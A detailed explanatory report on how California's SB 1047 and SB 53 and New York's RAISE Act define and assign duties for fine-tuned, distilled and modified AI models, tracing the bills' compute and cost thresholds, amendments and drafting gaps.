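# How California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act Treat Fine-Tuned and Modified AI Models

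## Fine-tuning, training compute and the two questions a law must answer

California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act address the safety of the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Their drafters were concerned about extreme harms, such as someone using a model to help create a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 but signed SB 53 a year later, and it is now in force. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also enacted a law on such models.

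All three measures cover only models trained with a very large amount of computation. Developers routinely build new models by modifying existing ones, often at a tiny fraction of the original cost, and whoever makes the change may have no connection with the company that trained the original. Legislators who set a compute threshold therefore have to decide when a modified model is covered and who is responsible for it.

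### How developers make and change a model

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. The amended RAISE Act defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. Anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can run the model.

Initial training, or pre-training, gives the weights their first useful values. The model predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training software compares the prediction with the real fragment and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This is repeated across trillions of fragments. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of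 dollars.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on additional data, using the same mechanism as the original training. For example, a hospital supplier might take a general model and continue training it on radiological images. The version of SB 1047 that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed defined the term equally broadly, covering any adjustment of a trained model's weights by exposure to additional data. That definition would include training on anything from a hundred examples to a trillion words, so the term alone doesn't indicate the size of the change.

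In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a person or program scores them, and the software adjusts the weights to raise the score. Some scores reflect human preferences, while others come from an automatic check, such as whether code runs or a sum is correct. This kind of training can use a lot of computation because the model has to generate many attempts before it improves. It has also become more important. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in ability have come increasingly from training after the initial run and from extra computation at the time of use.

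In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a strong "teacher" model so that the student gains similar abilities. The teacher's weights don't change, and the student's developer doesn't need access to them, so the method works even when the teacher's owner keeps the weights private. Some researchers have produced highly capable students from as few as 1,000 of a teacher's examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Distillation spreads abilities quickly but does not advance the best models, because it needs a better model to start from. A count of the operations in the student's own training may reveal little about where its abilities came from.

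A developer can also make a model far more useful, or more dangerous, without changing its weights, by adding a web browser, a memory, a code interpreter or a program that lets it work through a long task in steps. These additions do not count toward training compute. The bill text before the Assembly committee classed them as "post-training modification", together with fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards.

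| Kind of change | Effect on weights | Computation for training |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training | Sets them | Very large |
| Fine-tuning | Changes them | Usually a small fraction of initial training |
| Reinforcement learning | Changes them | Ranges from small to substantial |
| Knowledge distillation | Changes the student's, leaves the teacher's alone | Often small for the student |
| Adding tools or software | None | None, though running the model may cost more |

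### Counting operations and pricing them

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one arithmetic operation, such as a single multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations, and for large models the totals are so big that people write them as powers of ten. (FLOP per second, a similar-looking term, measures the speed of a chip.)

Developers have two standard ways to arrive at the total. They can work from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, by each chip's top speed, and by the share of that speed which the run really achieved. Or they can work from the model:

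training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. The 6 in the formula comes from roughly two operations per weight to process each token and four more to work out how the weight should change. Some models use only some of their weights for each token, and only those weights count in the formula.

The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights, and Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train it. Under the formula, those figures imply about 15.6 trillion tokens of training text.

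Neither method gives an exact figure. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, puts the larger model's training compute at about 4.6 × 10^23 operations, based on utilisation rates measured while training the smaller one. The developers calculate that assuming a flat 30 percent utilisation would have given a figure lower by a factor of 2.2. The model is too small for this difference to affect its legal status, but a similar difference could decide whether the law applies to a model close to a threshold.

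The formula also shows why fine-tuning takes so little compute. The number of weights stays the same, and only the number of training tokens falls. The Assembly committee compared an estimate of 13 trillion training tokens for GPT-4, taken from a leak that it warned might be unreliable, with the roughly 200,000 tokens at which OpenAI's customers begin to see a fine-tuned model behave differently. The second figure is about one 65-millionth of the first. More extensive later training takes more compute, but it can still be a small amount compared with the initial run. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports 5.7 × 10^22 operations across all training stages, of which the final post-training stage accounted for about 3.6 × 10^20, or 0.6 percent.

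Cloud companies rent out AI chips (GPUs) by the hour, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation behind AI models, uses the rental price to convert operations into dollars. It divides the total number of operations by the number a chip actually completes in an hour, then multiplies the resulting chip-hours by the hourly price.

Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, a newsletter article from the week of Llama 3.1's release, estimated that 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million, or $1 per 10^18 operations. At that rate, 10^20 operations cost $100, 10^24 cost $1 million, and training the largest Llama 3.1 model would have cost about $38 million.

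The rate is a rule of thumb, and actual costs can differ greatly from it. EngGPT2's developers estimated 250,000 chip-hours at €2 each, or €500,000, while the rate would give only $57,000. They used an older chip, the Nvidia A100, and their numbers imply that they got about a fifth of its top speed. On the newer Nvidia H100, 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million at an assumed $2 an hour and 40 percent utilisation, which is much closer to the rate.

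SB 1047 used a dollar test as well as a count of operations. Its text, in Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, called for "average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training", as the developer reasonably assessed them. A developer that owned its chips would thus have had to price its training as if it had rented them, and would not have counted salaries or data. The market price is itself an estimate. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes hourly indexes that combine rental quotes from many sellers, supplemented by surveys of contract prices.

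### Why open-weight release matters

The original developer's (whoever did the initial training) control over later changes depends on how it releases the model. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send in data for fine-tuning. They can inspect the data, refuse the job, monitor how customers use the result, and fix a fault for everyone at once.

Other companies publish the weights. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and the original developer cannot recall the copies or make anyone install a corrected version. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which stops casual users, but copies on private computers remain. The original developer also does not see who fine-tunes the model, on what data, or whether the purpose is to remove the refusals the developer trained into it. Researchers are working on ways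 to tell whether one model is a fine-tuned or distilled version of another, but identifying marks that survive modification are still an open problem, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A regulator might therefore struggle even to determine which original model a troublesome one came from.

There are still good reasons to publish weights. Researchers can examine the model directly, users can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and people who could never pay for a frontier training run can adapt the model to a minority language or a medical speciality. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best private ones. A rule that holds the original developer responsible for every later modification burdens open-weight releases most, and much of the opposition to SB 1047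 came from people who depended on them.

### Two questions

Every rule on modified models must settle whether a modified model counts as regulated and who owes the duties for it. For an unmodified model, the second question hardly arises because the company that trained it owes the duties, so people often conflate the two.

In a hypothetical case, Company A trains a model of 400 billion weights with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights. Company B, a downstream developer (one that modifies a model someone else trained), downloads them and fine-tunes the model on 40 million tokens of legal documents. B's fine-tuning takes about 10^20 operations by the formula above and costs around $100.

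Suppose the law regulates models trained with more than 10^26 operations. On a cumulative count, which adds the original training run to later modifications, B's version is above the threshold, as the model was before B modified it. On an own-compute count, which includes only the compute used by the person being regulated, B is far below it. But neither count determines who must test B's version, publish a safety report on it or notify the state when something goes wrong. If legislators treat the version as a regulated model, they could give those duties to B, which alone knows what it changed, or to A, which has the money and the expertise. They could also decide that $100 of fine-tuning does not create a new regulated model and still hold A responsible for B's version as a copy of its own, which is close to how SB 1047 treated lightly modified copies.

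Suppose instead that company A trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and company B fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^25. Neither company has used 10^26 operations, but B's model took 1.1 × 10^26 in total. If the law counts cumulative compute to decide which models it regulates, and places duties only on a person who has used more than 10^26 operations, B's model is regulated but nobody has any duties for it.

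Each way of assigning the duties has drawbacks. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares rules that bind the modifier with rules that bind the original developer. Downstream developers are numerous and range from individuals to large corporations, and they may know too little about the underlying model to find or reduce the risks they have added. Original developers are fewer and richer, but they cannot foresee every modification, and a company held responsible for all of them may forbid harmless ones. Williams and colleagues expect that original developers will need to have some duty to guard against dangerous modifications. They would regulate modifiers directly only if those modifiers could still raise risk to an unacceptable level. Their article deals mainly with the European Union and the United Kingdom, but California's legislators had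 faced the same choice a year earlier.

### Dates

- **February 7, 2024:** State Senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047 in California.
- **September 29, 2024:** Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047 after the legislature has passed it.
- **September 29, 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, which the law firm Goodwin (2025) describes as a less strict successor to SB 1047.
- **December 19, 2025:** Governor Kathy Hochul signs the RAISE Act in New York, the date given in New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025).
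- **January 1, 2026:** SB 53 takes effect.
- **March 27, 2026:** Hochul signs amendments that align the RAISE Act with SB 53, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports.
- **January 1, 2027:** The RAISE Act takes effect. Registration for large developers had already opened by mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

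## SB 1047's first definition of a derivative and the 25 percent test, February to June 2024

Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), on February 7, 2024. The bill originally defined a "derivative model" as any AI model derived from another, regardless of how much training the modifier did. The definition explicitly included copies of a model, whether modified or not, and combinations of a model with other software. It excluded only an "entirely independently trained" model.

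The legal model that company B made with $100 of fine-tuning in the earlier example would have been a derivative. So would the unmodified copy that B downloaded and a chatbot program that B wrote around it. If B had trained the copy for another year, with ten times the compute of the original run, the result would still have been a derivative because it began as a copy. Knowledge distillation is harder to classify. A student model is not a copy of its teacher in the ordinary sense, but a lawyer could argue that a model trained on another model's outputs is not "entirely independently" trained.

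### Duties for "nonderivative" models only

Most of the bill's duties applied only to a covered model "that is not a derivative model". Before training such a model, a developer had to secure the weights against theft, build in the ability to shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol. After training, it had to test for a "hazardous capability", meaning one that would make it significantly easier to cause certain disasters, such as mass casualties from a weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A developer that could reasonably rule out such a capability was exempt from most of the other duties. The bill's term for this was first "positive safety determination" and later "limited duty exemption".

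A company that fine-tuned someone else's model therefore had almost no duties under the bill, however much it trained. The April 8 text did not limit one duty, a periodic review of safeguards, to nonderivative models until legislators added the word "nonderivative" in June. The omission probably made little difference, because the review covered safeguards adopted under provisions that did not bind fine-tuners.

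The original developer's duties also covered derivatives. Its protocol had to give reasonable assurance that the developer would not enable anyone to produce a derivative with a hazardous capability, or that its safeguards would prevent the resulting harm. A developer that could not rule out hazardous capabilities needed reasonable safeguards before release to stop people from using the model or a derivative to cause a disaster. It could not release the model while an unreasonable risk of that remained.

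The original developer also had to provide "reasonable requirements" for whoever built derivatives. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March 20 version, described these as requirements placed on the derivative's developer. Any rules for fine-tuners would thus have come from the original developer, presumably through the model's licence, and not directly from the state.

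The Senate amended the bill five times, on March 20, April 8, April 16, April 30 and May 16. By April 16 the bill had become the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), and "limited duty exemption" had replaced the older term. The April 16 and May 16 versions both kept the February definition of a derivative word for word. The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1.

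### An original developer answerable for someone else's model

Suppose company C downloads A's model, trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and uses 1.2 × 10^27 operations to train it further. C has supplied about 91 percent of the compute in the finished model, which may have very different abilities from the model A released. Under the Senate's text, C's model was still a derivative, so C had no duty to test it, and A was responsible for guarding against its misuse.

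In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz called this the biggest issue with the earlier versions of the bill. He read them as making anyone who released open weights potentially fully liable for unrelated models that other people later trained on top of theirs.

The testing rules made the problem worse. A developer seeking an exemption had to allow for "the possibility of posttraining modifications", a term that included additional training and had no upper limit. Read literally, this standard was impossible to meet, because someone with enough chips and data can make almost any model dangerous, even one that was harmless when released.

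A court would probably not have gone that far. The bill required "reasonable" safeguards and prohibited release only where the risk was "unreasonable", and a judge could easily have found that A had no reasonable way to foresee C's training run. But A had to decide whether to publish its weights before any court ruled, and a cautious company might have kept them private.

The same wording also created a loophole, because the definition covered derivatives of any AI model, including models too small for the bill to regulate. A company could have taken a small open-weight model, trained it with another 10^27 operations, ten times the bill's threshold, and called the result a derivative. Neither that company nor the small model's developer would have had any duties before training, because the small model was below the threshold and the new one was a derivative.

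MultiState's policy newsletter article *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* lists derivative models among the bill's sticking points. According to Transformer's news report *Wiener*, Wiener promised at a town hall shortly before the June amendments that original developers would not be liable for the effects of their model once someone else had significantly fine-tuned it. He had not yet set a numerical threshold for "significantly".

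### The 25 percent test

The California Legislature's June 5 text kept the old definition of a derivative and added a second exclusion, alongside the one for independently trained models. A model was no longer a derivative if someone fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the computing power "used to train the original model", measured in integer or floating-point operations. A fine-tuned model could qualify for this exclusion with or without other software attached, but adding software alone was not enough.

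The table shows how much fine-tuning the 25 percent test requires for original models of three sizes. Costs are based on a rule of thumb of $1 per 10^18 operations. Llama 3.1 405B fell below the bill's threshold and is included only to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Original model | Original compute | Fine-tuning must exceed | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the bill's threshold | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 | $25 million |
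| Ten times the threshold | 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^26 | $250 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B (not covered) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 9.5 × 10^24 | $9.5 million |

Mowshowitz, who had proposed much the same fix, welcomed the amendment. He argued that below 25 percent the original developer has done most of the work and should bear the consequences. That is true, but the test favoured original developers more than his reasoning required. At exactly 25 percent, the original developer has supplied 80 percent of the total compute, and a rule based on who did most of the work would have set the threshold at 100 percent.

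Compute is also a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. For Llama 3.1 405B, 25 percent of the original compute corresponds to about 3.9 trillion tokens of further training, roughly 20 million times the 200,000 tokens at which OpenAI's customers begin to notice a difference in a fine-tuned model. Company B would have had to repeat its $100 job 300,000 times before Company A stopped being responsible for the result. The amendment therefore relieved original developers of responsibility only for other companies' very large training projects.

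Because the limit was a percentage of the compute used to train the original model, larger models could be fine-tuned more and still count as derivatives. A company could have spent $200 million fine-tuning a model trained with 10^27 operations, using 2 × 10^26 more, and the result would still have been a derivative. Another company that trained a model from scratch with 1.1 × 10^26 operations, for roughly $110 million, would have been subject to every duty in the bill. There is no obvious safety reason to treat the larger project more leniently.

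The amendment also left a gap above the 25 percent threshold. Passing 25 percent ended a model's derivative status, but the bill regulated a nonderivative model only if it was a covered model, which under the June 5 text meant one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. The amendment did not specify whether the original training run counted toward those figures. If someone used 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a model trained with 10^26, counting both runs would give 1.3 × 10^26 and make the result a covered model. Counting only the fine-tuning would give 3 × 10^25, so the model would be neither a derivative nor covered, and nobody would be responsible for it. Mowshowitz assumed that responsibility passed to the modifier, and the drafters very likely intended the same, but they did not write that into the amendment.

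The amendment also did not apply the 25 percent limit to the testing rules, so a developer seeking an exemption still had to allow for post-training modifications of any size. The June 5 text did lower the standard of proof. Instead of having to reasonably exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability, a developer had to provide "reasonable assurance" against it, which the text specified did not mean full or practical certainty.

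### What a fine-tuner had to know

A fine-tuner could not apply the test without knowing how much compute was used to train the original model, and companies often keep that figure private. The June 5 text therefore added a disclosure duty. An original developer that gave access to its model in a form that allowed fine-tuning had to give downstream developers enough information to work out whether they had passed the threshold. Mowshowitz summarized the duty as "tell us how many flops you trained on, so we can divide by four."

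The disclosure duty left out three groups of developers. It was one of the steps required before releasing a covered model without a limited duty exemption, so developers with an exemption did not have to disclose anything. Developers of models below the threshold did not have to either, although someone might build a very large model on top of one. The duty also bound only the developer of the nonderivative version. If company B fine-tuned company A's model and passed it on to company D, B did not have to tell D how much compute it had added.

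If B used 15 percent of A's original compute and D used another 15 percent, neither company would have passed 25 percent alone, but together they would have used 30 percent. The text also did not make clear whether D should add B's share to its own, or whether the "original model" was A's model or the one D had received from B.

Even with the right figure, a fine-tuner had to count its own operations the same way the original developer had, and the definition specified the unit but not how to count. A discrepancy as large as the one between the Thomson estimates, a factor of 2.2, could turn a share of 15 percent into 33 percent, which would cross the 25 percent threshold and change which company was responsible.

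The bill also left unclear which kinds of training counted. The June 5 text defined fine-tuning as training with "new data" after initial training. Mowshowitz wanted the text to make clear that this included further training in the style of pre-training, which is how a company would most likely use so much compute. The definition did not mention reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored outputs. Those outputs may well be "new data", but a company close to the threshold would have had a reason to argue for whichever reading suited it.

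### The copying loophole

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found another fault in the definition when it took up the bill for its June 18 hearing. A derivative could be an unmodified copy, and the definition did not require anyone other than the original developer to own or operate it. The committee pointed out that a developer could train a model, copy it unchanged to different hardware, and claim that the copy was an exempt derivative. The 25 percent test did not close this loophole, because copying a model involves no fine-tuning.

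A court might not have let a developer avoid the bill's duties by releasing a copy of its own model as a derivative. The duties before training would have applied before there was a model to copy. The duties before release bound the developer of "the nonderivative version" of a covered model, and a judge could have read that phrase to include a company that released its own copy. Still, the bill exempted derivatives from most of its requirements, so a developer facing an expensive safety test could have argued from the literal text that it didn't have to run the test.

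The committee's amendments removed the word "nonderivative" from the duties and applied them to "covered models and covered model derivatives". A covered model derivative was a copy of a covered model that was unmodified, modified other than by fine-tuning, combined with other software, or fine-tuned with less than a set amount of compute. The developer was whoever had trained the covered model, either from scratch or by fine-tuning an existing covered model with enough compute to make a new one. Before using or releasing either the model or a derivative, the developer had to assess the model's ability to cause critical harm and put reasonable safeguards in place for both, so it could no longer avoid these duties by copying the model to another machine.

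The rewrite also limited three duties to derivatives under the developer's control: securing them, being able to shut them down, and reporting safety incidents involving them. The duty to take reasonable safeguards against critical harm still covered derivatives outside the developer's control, so an original developer remained responsible for lightly modified copies on other people's computers. This was the main complaint of those who published open-weight models.

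A fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning compute replaced the 25 percent share. A fine-tuner would now need to know only whether the original was a covered model and how much compute its own fine-tuning had used, and the committee struck out the disclosure duty. LegiScan's *Bill Texts*, a list of the bill's printed versions, dates the next version June 20, fifteen days after the 25 percent test first appeared.

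## SB 1047's final test of computing power and cost, June to September 2024

SB 1047 kept its fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning until the end of the session, but for most of the summer the threshold had no cost figure attached. Foley & Lardner (2024) and Orrick (2024), two law firms that summarised the bill in July, gave only the number of operations for fine-tuning, and BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* lists no new printed version between July 3 and August 19.

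Amendments in mid-August added the dollar figure. Nathan Calvin described it in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* as a "permanent fine-tuning threshold" of $10 million that would protect open-source developers. Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors. The Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate accepted the changes 30 to 9 the next day, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

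### The enrolled definitions

The enrolled text, meaning the final version that both houses passed, is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). Until January 1, 2027, it recognised two ways of making a covered model:

- **Initial training:** more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million.
- **Fine-tuning a covered model:** at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million.

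A model had to meet both the operations test and the cost test. The developer worked out the cost from average market prices for cloud computing on the day training or fine-tuning began.

Fine-tuning could produce a covered model only if the starting model was covered. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, was not covered, so the fine-tuning test would not have applied even if a company had spent $50 million fine-tuning it with 5 × 10^25 operations.

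The bill defined fine-tuning as using "additional data" to change the weights of a covered model or a derivative of one. Further training of a smaller model, however long, was therefore not fine-tuning, and the initial-training test applied to it. The enrolled text closed the February text's loophole for very large training runs that started from a small model, since such a run would have produced a covered model.

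The enrolled text kept the four kinds of covered model derivative from the June amendments:

1. an unmodified copy of a covered model;
2. a copy with post-training modifications "unrelated to fine-tuning", such as new tools;
3. a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, subject to a clause about cost;
4. a copy combined with other software.

A student model made by knowledge distillation fits none of these descriptions, because it is not a copy of its teacher. It would have been covered only if its own training was large enough.

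SB 1047's definition of fine-tuning did not mention reinforcement learning, but it probably covered it, because a model's own scored outputs are probably "additional data". If a court had decided otherwise, reinforcement learning would have been a modification unrelated to fine-tuning, for which the bill set no upper limit. A company could then have used 10^27 operations of reinforcement learning on someone else's model, and the result would still have been a derivative. SB 53 later avoided the problem by naming reinforcement learning in its definition.

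The "developer" was still whoever trained a covered model, from scratch or by fine-tuning. A fine-tuner could now become a developer by starting from a derivative as well as from a covered model, but had to pass the cost threshold as well as the operations threshold. The bill placed its safety duties for models on developers, so a company that fine-tuned below either threshold had none of those duties.

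### When operations mattered and when dollars did

At the rule-of-thumb price of $100 million per 10^26 operations, a fine-tuner would have spent $10 million after 10^25 operations. Making a new covered model took three times as many, 3 × 10^25, which would have cost $30 million. The $10 million test therefore had no effect at that price, because any fine-tuning that used enough operations would already have passed it.

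If computing became cheaper, the dollar test would determine whether a fine-tuned model was covered. The two thresholds coincide at a price of about $33 million per 10^26 operations, when 3 × 10^25 operations cost $10 million. At $20 million per 10^26, a fine-tuner could use 4 × 10^25 operations for $8 million and stay below the dollar limit.

The table applies both tests at several prices, assuming the same price for the original training and the fine-tuning.

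| Price of 10^26 operations | Initial training must exceed | Minimum fine-tuning | Cost of that fine-tuning | Fine-tuning as share of smallest covered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $140 million | 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | $42 million | 30% |
| $100 million | 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | $30 million | 30% |
| $50 million | 2 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | $15 million | 15% |
| $33 million | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | $10 million | 10% |
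| $20 million | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | $10 million | 10% |

In practice, compute prices for training and fine-tuning would often have differed, because the bill calculated each run's cost using prices on the date it started. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations, at $120 million per 10^26, would have stayed covered after prices fell. Someone who fine-tuned it later, at $20 million per 10^26, would have needed 5 × 10^25 operations, or 45 percent of the original compute, to become its developer.

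In *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz expected computing prices to fall quickly. He presumed that 3 × 10^25 operations would cost less than $10 million by January 1, 2027, and was very confident that 10^26 would cost less than $100 million. On that forecast, within a year of the law taking effect, the dollar figures would have determined whether it covered a model in nearly every case.

The developer assessed the cost itself, which the law firm Winston & Strawn thought might raise concerns about transparency (*Navigating California's SB 1047*, 2024). The concern was more serious for initial training than for fine-tuning. At the rule-of-thumb price, a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations cost $105 million, and a developer who assumed a slightly lower price would have avoided the law. A fine-tuner with a $30 million run would have had to understate the price by two thirds to do the same.

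### What regulators could change

The enrolled text required California's Government Operations Agency to update both computing-power thresholds by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve each change. If the agency missed the deadline, the original thresholds stayed in force. The agency could not change the $100 million and $10 million cost thresholds, which would have risen with consumer prices from 2026.

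This split fixed a weakness in the June version. Committee amendments had let a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, reset the fine-tuning threshold from 2027, and fine-tuning then had no dollar minimum. The Division had to target the models that posed the greatest risk, but the text did not stop it from setting a threshold low enough to cover a university laboratory. The August amendments abolished the Division and added the $10 million minimum. As Calvin pointed out, no agency could change that minimum, so fine-tuning runs that cost less would never have created duties for the people who made them.

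Mowshowitz concluded that the agency could raise the operations thresholds but not lower them, which is right only if prices fall as he expected. At $100 million per 10^26 operations, the agency could have cut the fine-tuning threshold from 3 × 10^25 to 10^25 operations before the dollar minimum meant that further cuts had no effect. Below $33 million per 10^26 operations, no cut would have had any effect.

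### One number for originals of every size

The earlier 25 percent test scaled with the computing power used to train the original model, but the new threshold was fixed at 3 × 10^25 operations. That equals 30 percent of the computing power for an original model trained with 10^26 operations, but only 3 percent for one trained with 10^27.

The change removed one oddity of the 25 percent test, which had let even a $200 million fine-tune of a model trained with 10^27 operations remain a derivative. Under the enrolled text, the fine-tuner would have become a developer after spending about $30 million, with the same duties as a company that trained a covered model from scratch.

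The test also meant that a fine-tuner who had supplied less than 3 percent of a very large model's total compute could become the developer of the resulting model, even though most of its abilities would have come from someone else's training run. The rule is still defensible, because a company that can spend $30 million on fine-tuning can usually pay for safety tests and knows better than anyone what it changed. The original developer also kept some responsibility under the bill. Its safety protocol had to describe how its testing addressed the possibility that people would use its model to create another covered model capable of critical harm.

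The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which proposed the fixed threshold, was more worried about fine-tuning below it. In its June analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), the committee noted that the original developer would have to guarantee that its model would remain safe after fine-tuning that used up to nearly a third of the original compute, and said it was "not clear that this is possible."

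As evidence, the committee compared the roughly 200,000 tokens that can change a fine-tuned model's behaviour with the 13 trillion tokens reportedly used in GPT-4's original training. It based the smaller figure on OpenAI's statement that changes begin after 50 to 100 examples, and assumed about 2,048 tokens per example.

The gap looks just as wide when the threshold is converted into tokens. For a model with 400 billion weights, each token of training takes about 2.4 × 10^12 operations, so 3 × 10^25 operations are enough for 12.5 trillion tokens. An unrelated party could have trained the model on nearly as much text as was reportedly used in GPT-4's original training, and the original developer would still have been responsible for the result.

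The comparison is limited because a change in behaviour may be harmless, as when a company teaches a model to write in its house style. The 200,000-token figure is not an estimate of what it takes to make a safe model dangerous, and the committee acknowledged that nobody yet knew what that would take. It expected evidence to accumulate and proposed letting regulators update the thresholds in response.

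The August amendments took away most of that remedy. If researchers had shown by 2027 that a few million tokens could make a safe model dangerous, the agency might have wanted to make fine-tuners responsible after much less training, but the $10 million minimum would have prevented it. At the rule-of-thumb price, $10 million buys about 4 trillion tokens of training for the same 400-billion-weight model. The minimum would have protected small fine-tuners by keeping the original developer responsible for their models, at least as the sponsors understood the bill.

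### Chains of fine-tuners

Several developers often fine-tune the same open-weight model in turn. The 25 percent test had left unclear whether each developer should count the computing power used by earlier ones, and a developer often cannot find out how much that was.

The August amendments settled that a fine-tuner would count only its own compute. Calvin explained that nobody could have obligations without personally using the full threshold amount for fine-tuning. The enrolled text sets this rule in its definition of a developer, which depends on how much compute and money a person uses to fine-tune a covered model or a derivative. A company that started from someone else's fine-tuned version would have counted only the compute and money it added.

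In a hypothetical case, company A trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Companies B, C and D then fine-tune it in turn, each starting from the previous version and using 2 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of about $20 million. None of these three is a developer, because each used less than the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. Together they used 6 × 10^25, which is twice the threshold and half of A's original compute.

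The sponsors' approach leaves A responsible for D's model. Mowshowitz also read the bill to mean that the original developer remained responsible for every fine-tune below the threshold. Nothing limited the length of the chain, so in principle later companies could together have added more compute than A had used without any of them becoming responsible. This is a smaller version of the problem that critics had found in the February text.

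The wording also allows a worse result, because the definitions of a covered model and a derivative refer to the compute used to fine-tune the model without saying that one person must have used it. D's model has received 6 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning in total, at a cost of $60 million. If a court had added the three runs together, the model would have had too much fine-tuning to be a derivative of A's. It would have been a new covered model, but no company would have met the definition of its developer. A court would probably have preferred to count each run separately and hold A responsible, but the text does not require that.

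If B had used 4 × 10^25 operations instead, B would have become the developer of a new covered model, and the versions that C and D built on it would most naturally have been derivatives of B's model.

Counting only the computing power each company uses itself gives companies a reason to split a large project into smaller ones. Calvin answered that common law standards, the rules that judges develop from case to case, would prevent people from coordinating their runs to evade the threshold. Mowshowitz agreed that a court would recognize the evasion and treat the threshold as met.

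The bill's text supported a better argument than either of them used. It defined a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". If B, C and D had planned their runs together, they would have counted as one person who had used 6 × 10^25 operations, and therefore as a developer. Another provision required courts to disregard corporate formalities when affiliated companies had structured themselves to avoid liability unreasonably and so prevented the recovery of penalties or damages.

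These provisions would have worked against a deliberate scheme if the Attorney General could prove one, but they would not have applied to three strangers who each downloaded the latest version of a model and improved it, as ordinarily happens in open-weight development.

The bill also had no explicit rule for a company that fine-tuned the same model repeatedly. If B used 2 × 10^25 operations in March and another 2 × 10^25 in June, B itself had used more than the threshold. But the bill priced compute "at the start of fine-tuning", which suggests a single run with one starting date. A judge would very likely have added the two runs together, because counting them separately would have let any company avoid the law by pausing between runs.

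### The cost clause in the definition of a derivative

When the drafters added the $10 million figure to the definition of a covered model, they put almost the same words into the definition of a derivative. Subdivision (f)(3) describes a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which, as reasonably assessed by the developer, exceeds ten million dollars". Read literally, this had the strange effect that a fine-tuned copy was a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

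| Operations used in fine-tuning | Cost | Result under the literal wording |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3 × 10^25 | Above $10 million | Covered model |
| Less than 3 × 10^25 | Above $10 million | Derivative |
| Less than 3 × 10^25 | $10 million or less | Neither |
| More than 3 × 10^25 | $10 million or less | Neither |

Almost all fine-tuning uses less than 3 × 10^25 operations and costs less than $10 million. The $100 legal model from the earlier example falls below both limits, as does a model cheaply fine-tuned to stop refusing dangerous requests. If such models were not derivatives, the original developer's duties concerning derivatives did not cover them. Fine-tuning with more than 3 × 10^25 operations for $10 million or less was impossible at 2024 prices, but would have become possible once prices fell below $33 million per 10^26 operations.

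The July version had no such gap, judging by Foley & Lardner's description of fine-tuned derivatives simply as those below 3 × 10^25 operations. The drafters most likely copied the cost clause from one definition to the other without reversing it. Fine-tuning fails a two-condition test if it misses either condition, so the clause should have covered fine-tuning that used too few operations or cost too little.

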